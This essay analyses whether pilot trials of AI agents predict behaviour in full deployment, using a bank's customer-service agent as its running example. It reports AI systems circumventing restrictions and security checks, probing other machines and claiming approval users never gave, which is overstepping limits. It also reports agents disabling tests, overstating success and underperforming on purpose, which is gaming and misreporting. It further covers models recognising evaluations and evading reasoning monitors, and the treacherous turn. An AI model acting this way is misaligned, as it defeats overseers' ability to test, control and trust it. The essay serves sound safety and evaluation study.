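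A language model could now answer the questions that the front-desk robots couldn't, so those failures are weak evidence about current agents. The passport problem is more relevant, because a count of guests who checked in at a robot desk would have left out the employees standing beside the robots and made the robots look useful. The hotel's early publicity could not show whether the robots would save work once they were no longer a novelty.

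There is little public evidence about newer agents in hotels and holiday rentals. One of the more informative accounts, *Why These Operators Are Skipping the Pilot Phase* (Schulz, 2026), covers Evolve, a holiday rental company that deliberately skipped the pilot stage. It reported that the share of guests' conversations Evolve's system resolved without an employee rose from 30% to 60% in about 120 days. Arun Nagarajan, the company's head of product and technology, acknowledged mistakes and "a few embarrassing moments". Evidence from the first month would therefore have described a system with much more human help than it had in the fourth.

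Nagarajan argued that companies hold a pilot to a lower standard and may not bother to connect it to their other systems. A pilot can therefore understate what a well-supported system would achieve. Skipping the pilot also avoids the problem of special conditions that later disappear, but it exposes every guest to the early mistakes. That may be acceptable for routine questions about a rental, where most errors are easy to correct, but would be a poor model for a bank's pension advice.

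Large hotel chains have announced more AI deployments than they have published results for. Marriott released a test version of an AI search tool before a planned rollout to 283 million loyalty members, according to Hospitality Net's *Marriott International Introduces Ask Bonvoy™ a New AI-Powered Search Experience* (2026). The tool helps people find hotels and is not an autonomous agent. Choice Hotels adopted a common system for agents across its 22 brands in April 2026, but the hotel consultancy Horwath HTL labels that case a deployment announcement without results.

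Suppliers do offer figures, but these are hard to interpret. Quiq, which sells AI agents, says that customer satisfaction scores at an unnamed global hotel brand were several percentage points higher in channels with Quiq's agent than in those without it. Guests who choose to send a message may differ from those who telephone, so the agent may not have caused the difference. HelloShift, another supplier, reported that its voice agent handled about 75% of hotel calls over 15 months without transferring them to staff. Thakur (2026), who presented the results, did not disclose the hotels or the number of calls. A call could also count as handled without a transfer if the caller received a wrong answer, or gave up and walked to the front desk.

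## Whether an AI system behaves the same on trial as in full deployment

The sixth premise is that a system behaves the same on trial as in full use. A hotel robot that breaks down when it gets wet will do so whether or not anyone is evaluating it. But the premise needs an argument for a language model, because the model's input describes its circumstances as well as its task, and its behaviour may depend on both.

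### Why good conduct might prove little

The philosopher Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined a future in which people have learned from long experience with driverless cars and military robots that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. It cooperates, increasingly so as they make it more intelligent, and they let it out. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it starts to pursue its own goals. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Applied to a pilot, the argument has four premises:

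1. The system has a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. It recognises that it is on trial, or that it lacks the opportunity to act on that goal.
3. It behaves well for that reason.
4. An aligned system would behave equally well in the same circumstances.

Therefore good conduct in the pilot does not distinguish the system from an aligned one.

The first premise holds if the system's choices consistently favour some result, such as high ratings, over what its developers wanted, even if the system is neither conscious nor malicious. The second fails if the system cannot tell a pilot from a rollout, or if it has the same opportunities in both. The third does not require a plan, since training could also produce a simple habit of behaving carefully whenever the input resembles a test. But Bostrom had a planner in mind. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes him calling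 good behaviour in the sandbox a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a step that helps towards almost any final goal, friendly or not.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a clean pilot should change the bank's mind. The odds that the agent is aligned are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

P(clean pilot | aligned) ÷ P(clean pilot | misaligned)

Suppose the bank starts with a 10% suspicion that its agent is misaligned, and that an aligned agent would have a 98% chance of a clean pilot. If a misaligned agent would cause a serious failure in one conversation in 5,000, on trial or not, it would have only a 1.8% chance of completing the pilot's 20,000 conversations without one. The ratio of the two chances is then about 53, and a clean pilot reduces the suspicion to 0.2%. If a misaligned agent would hold back during the pilot and cause a serious failure only once in 100,000 conversations, the ratio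 is 1.2 and the suspicion falls to 8.5%. If it would never cause one during the pilot, the ratio is about one and the suspicion stays at about 10%, however long the pilot lasts.

If the agent recognizes some of the pilot's conversations as part of a trial, the evidence is weaker in the same way as when some failures go unrecorded. If it behaves as it would in the rollout in only a tenth of the conversations, and perfectly in the rest, the upper bound on its failure rate in the rollout is ten times as high as it would be if it behaved as in the rollout throughout the pilot.

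### Faults that need only an opportunity

Pilots miss many faults that the system isn't deliberately hiding, because those faults appear only when it gets longer tasks, wider permissions or higher stakes. For example, an agent may have a 2% chance of trying to get around a restriction each time one blocks its work. In a short task where it is blocked once, it will usually behave well. In a long task where it is blocked 50 times, it has a 64% chance of trying at least once (1 − 0.98^50), even though its tendencies are the same.

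Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that some training tasks presented the model with a login screen but no password, and accidentally rewarded it for guessing. When Anthropic tested its models on other tasks with a login screen, every model tried to guess the credentials every time. Nobody would see this behaviour in a pilot where the agent always has the right password.

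Bostrom also counted some opportunity-dependent cases as treacherous turns. For example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may at first do so by giving helpful answers and earning money. When it becomes capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It need not have been pretending earlier, because being helpful was the best method it had at the time.

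The two kinds of problem need different tests. If the fault is simple, the bank can give a copy of the agent longer tasks and higher limits in an isolated environment, and the fault should eventually appear. If the agent behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, it may behave well in this test too.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models now often recognise tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI tracked this during the training of its reasoning model o3. During capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though OpenAI had not been training it on such tests. Metagaming, the paper's broader term for any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, also became more common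 in capability tests.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) found that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48% of samples and recognised an alignment test in 14%. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic explained that the model had recognised the scenarios as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

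The research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted its answers. A model may also recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that concludes it should obey every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

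A correlation between recognising a test and behaving well is poor evidence that the recognition caused the behaviour. Apollo Research first reported that GPT-5 acted deceptively less often in samples where the model recognised an alignment test. After improving its graders, Apollo found that differences between test scenarios explained the pattern, and that within most scenarios there was no significant relationship. It withdrew its claim that the pattern was clear evidence that the model behaved better because it knew it was being tested.

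Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test give better evidence. Some suppress patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes such work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Other experiments tell the model that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, and the forum writer peralice (2026) did it in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a coding task designed to encourage cheating.

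| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content | Less stated awareness, more misaligned behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness | Modestly more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, little effect on other tests |
| Models in Hsu and Arnesen's study | Told that they were in an evaluation | No significant change |
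| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told that the task was part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told that the task was part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |

The result for Fable 5.2, from November 2026, comes closest to what the argument predicts. It is tentative, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and the table's figures come from one task. In a wider set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its better score partly reflects a better ability to recognise bait.

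Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for models that often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. Telling models the right or the wrong objective also changed their results substantially, in opposite directions. Safety evaluations apparently made these models' behavior look worse than it was. This is good evidence against a general habit of behaving well only in tests, although a model might still behave badly in some rare situation that had not yet come up in real use.

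### What a pilot reveals to the agent

A pilot differs from these tests because the use is real. If the bank's agent infers that its customers and their money are real, it will be right in both the pilot and the rollout. Closer supervision and narrower permissions are more likely to reveal to the agent that it is in a pilot.

The agent's standing instructions may mention a trial, or a refund limit that applies "for now". It may see employees' corrections to its earlier replies, or receive unusually tidy questions from staff testing it. If it can search the web, it may find the bank's own announcement of the pilot. If it keeps notes between conversations, it can combine these clues. But an agent that handles each conversation separately has no direct way to tell 500 conversations a day from 27,400, so it may not detect the difference that matters most to the bank.

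The bank can remove some clues about which stage the agent is in by using the same instructions in both stages and keeping employees' corrections out of the agent's view, but it cannot hide its limits on what the agent may do. If the bank protects customers by letting the agent refund only $20 in the pilot, then raises the limit to $5,000 in the rollout, the agent could behave differently because of that change.

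OpenAI raises a related concern that if a model behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check, it will behave well only when it expects that. For instance, a model may infer that nobody keeps logs where customers' data is sensitive, and the bank would then have most reason to worry about the conversations it monitors least.

A cautious misaligned system could behave well in a trial without recognising it, by treating every situation as a possible test and misbehaving only when it was sure that it was in real use and had a real opportunity. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses this idea under the name "deployment awareness". Removing signs of a trial from a pilot would not be enough to expose such a system, because it would wait for positive evidence that the trial was over.

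Brazilek and Ornament propose making real deployments look more like tests, so that a misaligned system is never sure enough to act. At the bank, this would mean keeping the pilot's notices and occasional staged cases in the rollout. But this would leave the misalignment in place and depend on the system never learning to tell deployment from testing. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests limiting what models know about their tests by removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training data. Cam acknowledges that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and has little experimental support so far.

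### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a pilot that did reveal misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had designed the general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI gave employees limited access to the model and monitored its behaviour.

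Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction and reported back to the user, but this model often kept trying. In one case, it was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in an internal channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly. It took about an hour to find a way around the restrictions meant to keep it from reaching the public site. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

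In another case, the model learned that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to obtain them, and when a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It openly described what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concludes from this case that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

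Its existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents, with tasks closer in length to those of real use.
- It trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, and that can pause the session and alert the user.
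- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected without a good reason to other machines assigned to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to connect to some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI restored limited internal access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

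The episode is good evidence that a pilot can expose misalignment that laboratory tests miss. The model pursued the tasks people gave it, but by means they had ruled out, and OpenAI learned this before giving more people access. The permitted length of a task also matters, because a pilot that stopped each session after 30 minutes would have missed the workaround that took an hour.

It is weaker evidence about strategic behaviour. The model openly described its workaround to the person it was working for, so OpenAI did not have to catch it hiding anything. The faults fit the simpler explanation that a persistent system with more time meets more restrictions and gets past some of them. The contest case also arose during an internal evaluation, so the faults did not all come to light through ordinary use.

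The account comes from OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in showing that its process worked. OpenAI did not disclose how many people used the model, how many sessions they ran or how often it misbehaved, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The account can cover only what OpenAI detected, and its statement about the weeks after access resumed depends on monitoring the company had just built. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed situations are imperfect.

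Limited access also did not contain all of the effects. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on it. This did no harm, but if the model had published customers' data instead, closing the submission would not have undone the leak.

Misbehavior detected in one model may have gone unnoticed in its predecessor. An outside partner of Anthropic found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its isolated environment. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor, but reported that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught this and several other recent security incidents.

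### Reading the model's reasoning

If an agent behaves well for the wrong reasons, its written reasoning may reveal them. Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of strategic behaviour. A likelihood ratio that is close to one for behaviour alone could then be much larger for behaviour and reasoning together. A pilot without serious failures would be stronger evidence of alignment if the agent also never reasoned about whether anyone was watching.

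Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its employees and its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew where it was deployed. Similarly, models seldom mentioned tests when replaying real conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulations.

But a model may stop writing down such thoughts and still act on them. In a test that tempts models to falsify records, the version of o3 from late in its capability training did so 95.2% of the time and showed metagaming in 54.9% of samples. The released version, after alignment training, falsified records 0.7% of the time and showed metagaming in 2.7% of samples. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest in general, or only to be honest in this sort of test and not to mention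 why.

Another test was not reassuring. It gave o3 a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, because a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, such as losing abilities. Between the same two versions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Training the model not to write such reasoning would be risky, because the model could learn to hide the reasoning instead of abandoning it.

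Newer models may also be better at keeping their reasoning uninformative. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded in 16 to 17% of attempts, about as often as the best earlier model. When the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, it succeeded in about 25%. Because the model was following instructions, these tests measure its ability to evade a monitor, not whether it would try to do so unprompted. The results suggest that monitors catch more when they can read a model's reasoning, but would still miss some of the cases that matter.

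### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally, so they do not have to rely on what it writes. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a program that turns the model's internal activity at a given word into an English description. In one simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nobody else mentioned a test, and the model did not mention one for most of the conversation, but the descriptions suggested that it was treating the exchange as a graded exercise.

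Anthropic's measurements suggest that models are increasingly recognising tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In November, it reported that 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had recognised a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

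The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had said almost nothing about how much better or worse those choices were than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results. That a model recognised a test in 43% of transcripts does not mean the recognition caused 43% of its good behaviour. Mythos 5.1 sometimes recognised a test of whether it would refuse a request and complied anyway.

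These methods have limits. A description of internal activity is another model's interpretation and may be wrong, and Anthropic applied this method mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The suppression experiments are also hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 cooperated more with misuse after researchers suppressed its awareness of tests, so it may have behaved better before because it thought it was being tested. But Anthropic suggested that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, including in real use. On that reading, the experiment removed a useful ability and did not expose a hidden tendency to misbehave. Suppression also had little effect on awareness that the model did not state, so the researchers may not have removed the awareness they were targeting.

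### How suspicious to be

Taken too far, the treacherous-turn argument would make all good behaviour worthless as evidence. If good conduct shows only that a dangerous system is clever enough to hide the danger, then no observation could count in the system's favour. People who deploy AI would have no reason to prefer an agent with ten years of good service to an untested one.

A clean trial record is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of one, only if a misaligned system would never slip. Such a system would have to recognise every trial, judge correctly when it has an opportunity, and avoid revealing its misalignment in its actions or reasoning across thousands of conversations. A system that does this unreliably will leave traces, so a long record without any is evidence against misalignment. The uncomfortable part of Bostrom's argument is that this evidence weakens as systems become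 more capable.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The users were doing ordinary work, so the study avoids the problem of artificial tests. In the larger, public set of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, both rates were 0.1% or less. A pilot there would have made agents look much better behaved than they were in the public sessions, though the two groups may have used different models for different work.

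Anthropic found similar conduct when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around a restriction, sometimes by claiming approval the user had never given. It did so to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of long-term deception. The bank's pilot could miss conduct this rare by chance, even if the agent wasn't behaving strategically.

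An agent therefore deserves more suspicion the more it could gain by waiting. The bank's agent has short conversations, keeps no notes between them and, if the bank leaves its limits unchanged, can do no more to any one customer in the rollout than in the pilot. It would gain little by waiting, so a clean record is nearly as strong evidence as the earlier calculations allow. An agent that works for days, remembers what it has learned and receives wider permissions after each success has more to gain from behaving well during the pilot, so the same record is weaker evidence of what it will do afterwards.

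## Designing the stages, comparisons and stopping rules

One pilot cannot test all six premises well, because the safeguards that protect customers also hide some of what the bank needs to know. The bank will learn more if it expands in stages and changes one condition at a time. If it raises the refund limit, withdraws the reviewers and adds 50 branches in the same week, and errors then increase, it won't know which change to reverse.

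### What each stage tests

| Stage | What the agent does | Premise it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Drafts replies that nobody sends | The cases resemble those of the rollout |
| Approval of each action | Proposes replies and actions, which an employee accepts or corrects | The bank's measures register the harm |
| Limited autonomy | Acts alone within low limits, with as much review as in the rollout | The agent behaves as well without close supervision |
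| Wider use | Acts alone at more branches | The pilot was large enough and its sites were typical |

In shadow mode, the agent can draft replies to written messages from every branch, so the bank learns which kinds of cases the agent handles badly before any customer is affected.

When employees approve each action, the bank can use their corrections to check cheaper measures, such as an automatic grader. A second person should also read a sample of the approved replies, because the employees approving them miss many errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations still appeared in the clinicians' final documentation.

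Limited autonomy shows whether the agent's good record depended on its reviewers. The bank can compare the error rate in replies sent without review with the rate in the agent's earlier drafts. A higher rate could mean that the agent had been more careful when it expected a check. It could also mean that conversations go differently once the agent conducts them alone, so somebody has to read the errors to tell which.

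Wider use adds volume, new sites and effects of scale such as queues and attacks, so the bank should raise the agent's refund limit and other permissions in a separate stage.

### How large the next stage can be

By the rule of three, n conversations without a failure leave a failure rate of up to about 3/n plausible. If the next stage has N conversations, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

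3N/n

A stage as large as everything before it therefore carries an upper bound of three expected failures, and a tenfold expansion carries one of 30. If the bank is willing to accept at most F expected failures, the largest stage it can plan is

N = F × n/3

With 20,000 clean conversations and F = 3, the next stage can have 20,000 conversations. If that stage is also clean, the following one can have 40,000, then 80,000, and so on. If each stage lasts 40 days, the bank would have 1.28 million clean conversations after six stages, and could offer the agent to every customer 240 days after the pilot. With F = 30, the next stage could have 200,000 conversations, and the agent could reach every customer after only 40 days.

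How many failures the bank should accept depends on how severe they are and whether it can reverse them. Let L be the average loss per failure that the bank cannot recover or put right, and B the total loss it will accept in one stage. Then F = B/L, and

N = B × n/(3L)

Suppose B is $60,000. If the failures are mistaken transfers of $2,000 and the bank recovers 90% of the money, L is $200 and the next stage can have 2 million conversations. If bad pension advice permanently costs a customer $20,000, L is $20,000 and F is three. The pilot had only 200 pension conversations, so the agent may advise about 200 more customers on pensions. The bank can therefore expand faster in tasks where mistakes cost less.

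Money cannot make up for some harms, such as the agent giving a customer's new address to a violent former partner. A bank that accepts no expected failures of this kind cannot justify expanding the deployment with the pilot's evidence alone. It would need another reason for confidence, such as separate software that prevents the agent from accessing addresses.

The bank can reduce the damage by stopping a stage early, but only if it notices failures quickly. The pilot's results are consistent with four serious failures a day in full use, and at that rate a 30-day delay would mean about 120 failures. The rule also assumes that failures are independent and that the bank's records show all of them. If only one failure in ten leads to a complaint, the bound is 30N/n. The bank also can't treat a stage as free of failures until any harms have had time to appear.

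### Random and difficult sites

The first five branches volunteered. The bank can avoid repeating that selection bias by drawing the next ones at random and not letting their managers decline. A small random sample can still miss an important problem. If 10% of branches have the problem, five random branches have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of including none of those branches.

The bank can therefore deliberately include some difficult branches, as long as it keeps their results separate. Suppose it classes 50 of its 500 branches as difficult, and draws five pilot branches from these and five from the other 450. If the agent's error rate is 2% at the difficult branches and 0.5% at the others, the simple average is 1.25%. Weighting each group by its share of all branches gives 0.65%, which is the better forecast for the whole bank if branches are about equally busy.

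A good result at difficult branches is strong evidence for expansion only if those branches are difficult for the agent. A branch with long queues and angry customers may exhaust its staff but give a language model no trouble. The model may struggle more at a quiet branch where customers ask about a pension scheme that closed in 1987.

Varied sites can take longer to prepare. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a Brazilian trial at 13 centres, chosen to represent the country's range of health care settings. In November 2025, 13 months after the trial's formal activation, only three centres were ready to enrol patients.

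### Starting sites in random order

Even a pilot at well-chosen sites needs a comparison, because results can change for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a hospital study that compared ten months of silent running with ten months of live alerts about deteriorating patients. Deaths fell among the patients the alerts targeted, but also among patients who did not trigger alerts, so staff training or the extra attention to deterioration may have produced some or all of the improvement.

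In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, but the sites start in random order. Those that have not started yet serve as controls for those that have. A simple model of the result Y at site s in period t is

Y = a_s + b_t + θ × D_st + chance

where a_s is what is usual at that site, b_t is whatever affects all sites in that period, and D_st is 1 if the site is using the system and 0 if not. The effect of the system is θ. Suppose complaints fall by 10% at branches that have just started using the agent, and by 8% over the same weeks at branches still waiting. A before-and-after comparison would credit the agent with the whole 10%, but it probably accounts for only about two points.

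*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used this design at four stroke centres in the Houston area. The software, Viz.AI, looks for a blocked large artery on scans of stroke patients and alerts the team by phone. Doctors made all treatment decisions. The hospitals sent the software their scans from the beginning, but staff received no alerts until their hospital's start date, so each site went from shadow mode to live use. The first hospital went live after four months, and the others followed at six-week intervals. The order was random except that the main academic hospital went last, because it had many trainees to prepare.

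Among 243 patients who had the clot removed, the alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from about 100 minutes. The main analysis did not adjust for changes over time, which are the usual reason for choosing a stepped-wedge design. With that adjustment, the estimate was 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1, so the evidence for a benefit is weaker than the main analysis suggests.

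Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not readily explain such a large fall, and they found no significant difference in how many patients were living independently after 90 days. The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it could not show how many people had a blockage that both the software and the doctors missed, or how much work false alerts caused.

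UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, ran a small stage before its trial of software from the company Abridge, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of the diagnoses recorded for billing fell from 79% to 35% during this early stage, which involved 20 clinicians. The drop came from the note template rather than the AI. Staff had simplified the template, and it no longer displayed the diagnoses that clinicians had entered. After a redesign and some training, accuracy rose to 80%, and the trial began on schedule.

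People found this fault by reading the records of 797 visits. UW Health's automatic monitoring tracked how often clinicians used the tool, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. All three measures worsened while the fault was present, but by amounts that could easily have been due to chance. A bank that watched only such measures could have rolled out its system with the fault still in it.

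In the trial, 66 clinicians started using the tool in week 1, 7 or 13, in random order. Burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and time on documentation fell by about 22 minutes a day, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. Afshar and Baumann (2026) reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that UW Health had extended the tool to 556 users by January 2026.

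Abridge could update its software during the trial without notice. UW Health could compare clinicians using the tool with those who had not started yet, which helped it distinguish the effects of an update from changes that affected every clinic. Once everyone had the tool, that comparison was no longer possible. Randomizing the order in which clinicians started also did not make them typical of all clinicians, since only those willing to use the software could join.

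A stepped-wedge trial can also produce unwelcome results. In *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*, Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm at the Mayo Clinic that picked out patients who would benefit most from an interpreter. Across 35 hospital units, patients did not get an interpreter any sooner. Such a trial normally ends with the system in use everywhere, so an owner who wants the results to determine whether the expansion continues has to decide beforehand which results would halt it.

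### Checking results repeatedly

The bank will want to check its results every day, but ordinary statistical tests do not allow for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the bank runs it once. If the bank retests all the data collected so far after each equal batch, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five batches and about 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

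Repeated attempts can also produce false reassurance. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one in 6,700 conversations, and the bank restarts its count after each failure until it gets 20,000 clean conversations in a row. Each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, but the bank can expect to get its clean run after about 127,000 conversations, or just over eight months at the pilot's pace, even if the agent has not become any safer.

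A sequential test sets limits that remain valid however often someone looks. Suppose the bank can accept one serious failure in 100,000 conversations at this stage, and wants to roll back if the rate is one in 10,000. After n conversations with x failures, the likelihood ratio is approximately

LR = 10^x × e^(−0.00009n)

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the record is under the higher failure rate than under the lower one. Each failure multiplies the ratio by ten, and each clean conversation reduces it slightly. The bank rolls back the deployment if the ratio reaches 20 and expands it if the ratio falls to 1/20.

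| Failures so far | Roll back if they came within the first | Expand after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 33,300 conversations |
| 1 | Never on one failure alone | 58,900 |
| 2 | 17,900 conversations | 84,500 |
| 3 | 43,500 | 110,000 |

If the agent's true rate is one in 100,000, the ratio has an expected value of 1 and on average neither rises nor falls from one conversation to the next. Because it also cannot be negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bank can therefore check after every conversation and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. The same reasoning in reverse limits the risk of expanding an agent that fails once in 10,000.

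The pilot's 20,000 clean conversations are not enough under this rule. The bank needs another 13,300, which would take 27 days at the same pace. The rule suits only an early stage, because one failure in 100,000 would still mean 100 a year across the bank. The bank would need 333,000 clean conversations to distinguish that rate from one in a million.

Software companies use such tests to stop a bad release quickly. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) names Netflix as an example and applies the method to data from a streaming company's canary release. The method works well there because playback errors are frequent and appear immediately. Developers can also apply the method before release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testing stop once an upper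 bound on the probability of a previously unseen failure falls below a chosen threshold.

Ruling out rare failures takes many live cases, even with a sequential test. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, proves a lower bound on the average number of cases any such test needs. Suppose the bank's limit is one failure per million conversations, and it wants at most a 5% chance of approving an agent that exceeds the limit. If it also wants an 80% chance of approving an agent that fails once in 10 million conversations, the test will need at least 2.8 million conversations on average for that agent.

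Each new version of an agent is another chance to pass by luck. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a single 5% error budget for all versions. The first version gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the shares keep shrinking so that they never add up to more than 5%. A rejection or rollback does not reset the count. This prevents a team from submitting versions until one passes, but the tenth version would need much stronger evidence than the first, even if it were better. Lonkar tested the scheme only in statistical simulations, not on a real agent.

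### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the old software, but as Lonkar points out, it does not reverse what the agent has already done outside it.

| What the agent did | What the bank still has to do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the wrong card | Unblock it | A traveller spent a night without money |
| Refunded a fee by mistake | Reclaim the money or write it off | A small loss |
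| Revealed account details | Change the account number and warn the customer | Someone still knows the customer's balance and address |
| Gave bad pension advice | Find and contact everyone who received it | Some customers have made transfers they cannot reverse |

The bank can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it held the agent's refunds for a day before paying them, a rollback on the same day could cancel them. Other actions, such as blocking a stolen card, have to happen at once. The bank needs low error rates for these because it cannot rely on cancelling them later.

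If the agent keeps notes between conversations, the version restored in a rollback may read what the faulty version wrote. Lonkar therefore recommends restoring earlier copies of the agent's memory as well as its instructions, and testing the rollback in advance. Lonkar also recommends stating a condition for stopping the pilot and giving someone the authority to stop it. At the bank, that person should probably not be the head of customer service, who proposed the rollout.

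Returning the work to humans also requires enough staff to do it. If one employee can handle 50 conversations a day, the bank would need about 550 people to replace the agent after the rollout. Commonwealth Bank briefly planned to cut 45 such jobs. A bank that has already made cuts like these may have to keep a faulty agent running while it hires.

### Simulation and gradual release at Nubank

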